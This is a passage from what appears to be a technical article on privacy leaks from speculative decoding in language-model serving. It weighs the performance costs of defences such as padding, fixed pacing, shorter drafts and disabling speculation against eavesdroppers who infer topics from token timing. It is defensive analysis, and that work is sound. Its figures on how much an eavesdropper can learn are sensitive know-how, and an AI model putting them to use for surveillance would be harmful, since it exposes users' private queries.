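Longer steps hide more but add more delay. If answer durations are spread evenly over a step, rounding up adds half a step on average, which is a large increase for short answers. Steps that double in length, such as 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds, limit the increase. A stream would then last at most twice as long as its text needed, except when the answer is shorter than the first step. Five possible durations carry at most 2.32 bits of information, too little to single out one of 50 equally likely questions. Over ten answers, the limit rises to 23 bits.

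*Time Will Tell* estimates the overhead of the strictest version, in which every response takes as long as the longest one expected. For Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2, the average slowdown was 93%, because Korean needed about twice as many tokens as the other languages. The slowdown was about 13% for the two models with more even token counts. Hiding the size of the text as well would require 67% padding for Tower and 108% for the other models.

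Asking the model to write answers of equal length would slow responses less, but it is unreliable. When the researchers asked for a 60-word explanation, the attack's average success rate on GPT-4o fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on three especially vulnerable tasks, where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. On Gemma 2, the rate rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

### How load changes the price

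A busy server may lose little speed by giving up speculation. Kozyrakis ran a longer test than the 112-request batch mentioned earlier, using Qwen3-32B with an average of 33.8 new requests per second. SGLang's default speculation slowed 31.4% of the requests. Kozyrakis's own controller, Cadence, reduced this share to 0.53% and achieved 1.30 times the throughput of ordinary generation and 1.26 times that of SGLang's default.

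These ratios imply that the default gained only about 3% over ordinary generation. An operator using it could turn speculation off under this load with little loss of throughput, and many users would get faster responses. Turning speculation off would lose an operator using Cadence about 23% of the server's throughput.

The speedup also depends on the type of drafter. *ChainFlow* (2026) describes a drafter that arranges its guesses in a tree, so the target model processes 33 positions for every request. With Qwen3.5-4B, it was 1.85 times as fast as ordinary generation for one request at a time and 1.12 times as fast for four. It was slower with eight, and with 128 its throughput was 0.45 times that of ordinary generation. EAGLE-3 and DFlash, which need far fewer positions checked per request, stayed faster than ordinary generation at every load tested.

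Some large models still benefit from speculation with many users. Red Hat (2026), a software company, tested EAGLE-3 with gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, and found that it improved both throughput and latency with up to 200 simultaneous requests. The company also reports a cost saving of 19%. There is therefore no single number of users above which operators can turn speculation off without losing performance.

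Turning speculative decoding off only at busy times would also leave the trace exposed when the server is quiet. Speculation gives users the largest speedup then, and other requests add the least noise to response timing.

The pace needed also depends on server load. If batching lengthened each iteration in the earlier example by 34%, the largest increase Ma and colleagues measured for dense models, each iteration would take about 48 milliseconds. The unpredictable answer would then need 7.5 seconds, so a 20-millisecond pace would no longer hide it. The operator could choose a slower pace that works at the busiest hour or change the pace with the load. A changing pace would reveal how busy the server was, but not what a user was reading, as long as the operator set it without using acceptance rates and applied the same pace to everyone.

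### The operator's options

The table shows how much each of the main choices slows serving. The measurements come from different models and machines, so they give the rough size of each slowdown but not a ranking.

| Option | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation off, one request at a time | Gaps between tokens 1.3 to 4.3 times as long | Measured by Ma and colleagues |
| Speculation off, busy server | 3% less throughput than the SGLang default, 23% less than Cadence | Calculated from Kozyrakis's results |
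| One-token instead of three-token drafts, one request at a time | 15% less throughput | Measured in *TableTune* |
| Draft length that ignores the text, four requests | 5% less throughput | Calculated from results in *HybridSpec*, described below |
| Responses as long as the longest one | 13% or 93% more time, depending on the model | Estimated in *Time Will Tell* |
| One token every 20 ms | 6.0 s instead of 3.2 s or 5.6 s | Invented example |
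| No streaming | No text until the answer is complete | No published measurement of the cost to users |

**Turning speculation off for sensitive requests** removes the trace, but choosing those requests by subject would create a new signal. If only medical questions produced one token per iteration, an eavesdropper could recognise them by their steady stream. An operator can avoid this by turning speculation off for a whole service, such as a hospital's chatbot. The service's requests would ideally run on separate servers, because in a shared batch they would still wait while the server checks other customers' drafts. Without further protection, an eavesdropper could still see token lengths and the length of the answer.

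The loss affects the operator as well as the user. Giving up a 54% energy saving means using about 2.2 times as much energy per token. For Qwen3-4B in batches of 64, where the saving was 19%, energy use per token would rise by about 23%.

**Shorter drafts** reduce what each iteration can reveal. With one-token drafts, an iteration yields one or two tokens and reveals at most one bit. Under the constant-rate model, the average evidence for an acceptance rate of 0.8 over 0.5 falls from 0.82 to 0.28 bits per iteration. But the response also needs more iterations, so an eavesdropper would still collect ten bits after about 65 tokens, up from 41. A short paragraph could contain that many tokens. In the NetEcho experiments on vLLM, halving the draft length barely lowered the accuracy of medical topic detection.

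Short drafts help more with total duration. If each drafted token adds 1.5 of the extra 6 milliseconds in the invented example, an iteration with a one-token draft takes 31.5 milliseconds. The predictable answer would take 5.3 seconds and the unpredictable one 6.3, so the gap would shrink from 2.4 seconds to about 1 second. Short drafts can also be faster on a busy server. With Qwen3-4B and EAGLE-3 on an H100 chip, *TableTune* found that one-token drafts gave the highest throughput at 128 requests, where three-token drafts lost 12%.

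Sending the answer all at once hides the order of the counts and keeps the server's gains from speculative decoding. It suits tasks where nobody reads the text as it arrives, such as labelling documents or writing a summary for later. The response time and total size still reveal information, so the operator would also need to round them up.

**A draft schedule that ignores the text** is a more limited protection. Several recent systems instead adjust drafting to the text to gain speed. *APEX* (2026) proposes using the text's entropy and repetitiveness to guide how far ahead to draft. *HybridSpec* (2026) sets one draft length for the whole batch, based on the estimated number of tokens each request would gain. With four simultaneous requests, a fixed draft length kept most of HybridSpec's speedup, producing 472 tokens per second with the same improved software routines, compared with 497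 for HybridSpec and 358 without speculation.

A table that sets draft length by the number of active requests also ignores the text. The controller in *TableTune* depends partly on the text because it updates such a table using recent acceptance counts from all users. Switching draft lengths can itself reduce throughput. On an H100 chip with vLLM's default method of running models, using a table reduced throughput by 30% to 43% because the engine could no longer use its fastest way of launching work on the chip. A newer method in vLLM avoids most of this loss.

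Even with a fixed schedule, the number of tokens that the target model accepts can vary. No exact drafter can guarantee more than one token per iteration for every possible text, so the output still needs pacing to hide the trace from a network eavesdropper.

**Speedups that work equally well for all text** do not make timing depend on the content. Carlini and Nasr list three: distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one; quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits; and FlashAttention, which reduces the time spent moving data. Distillation and quantisation can make answers worse, so an operator who relies on them may give up quality instead of speed to gain privacy. Many operators already use these methods and may have little speed left to gain from them when they turn speculation off.
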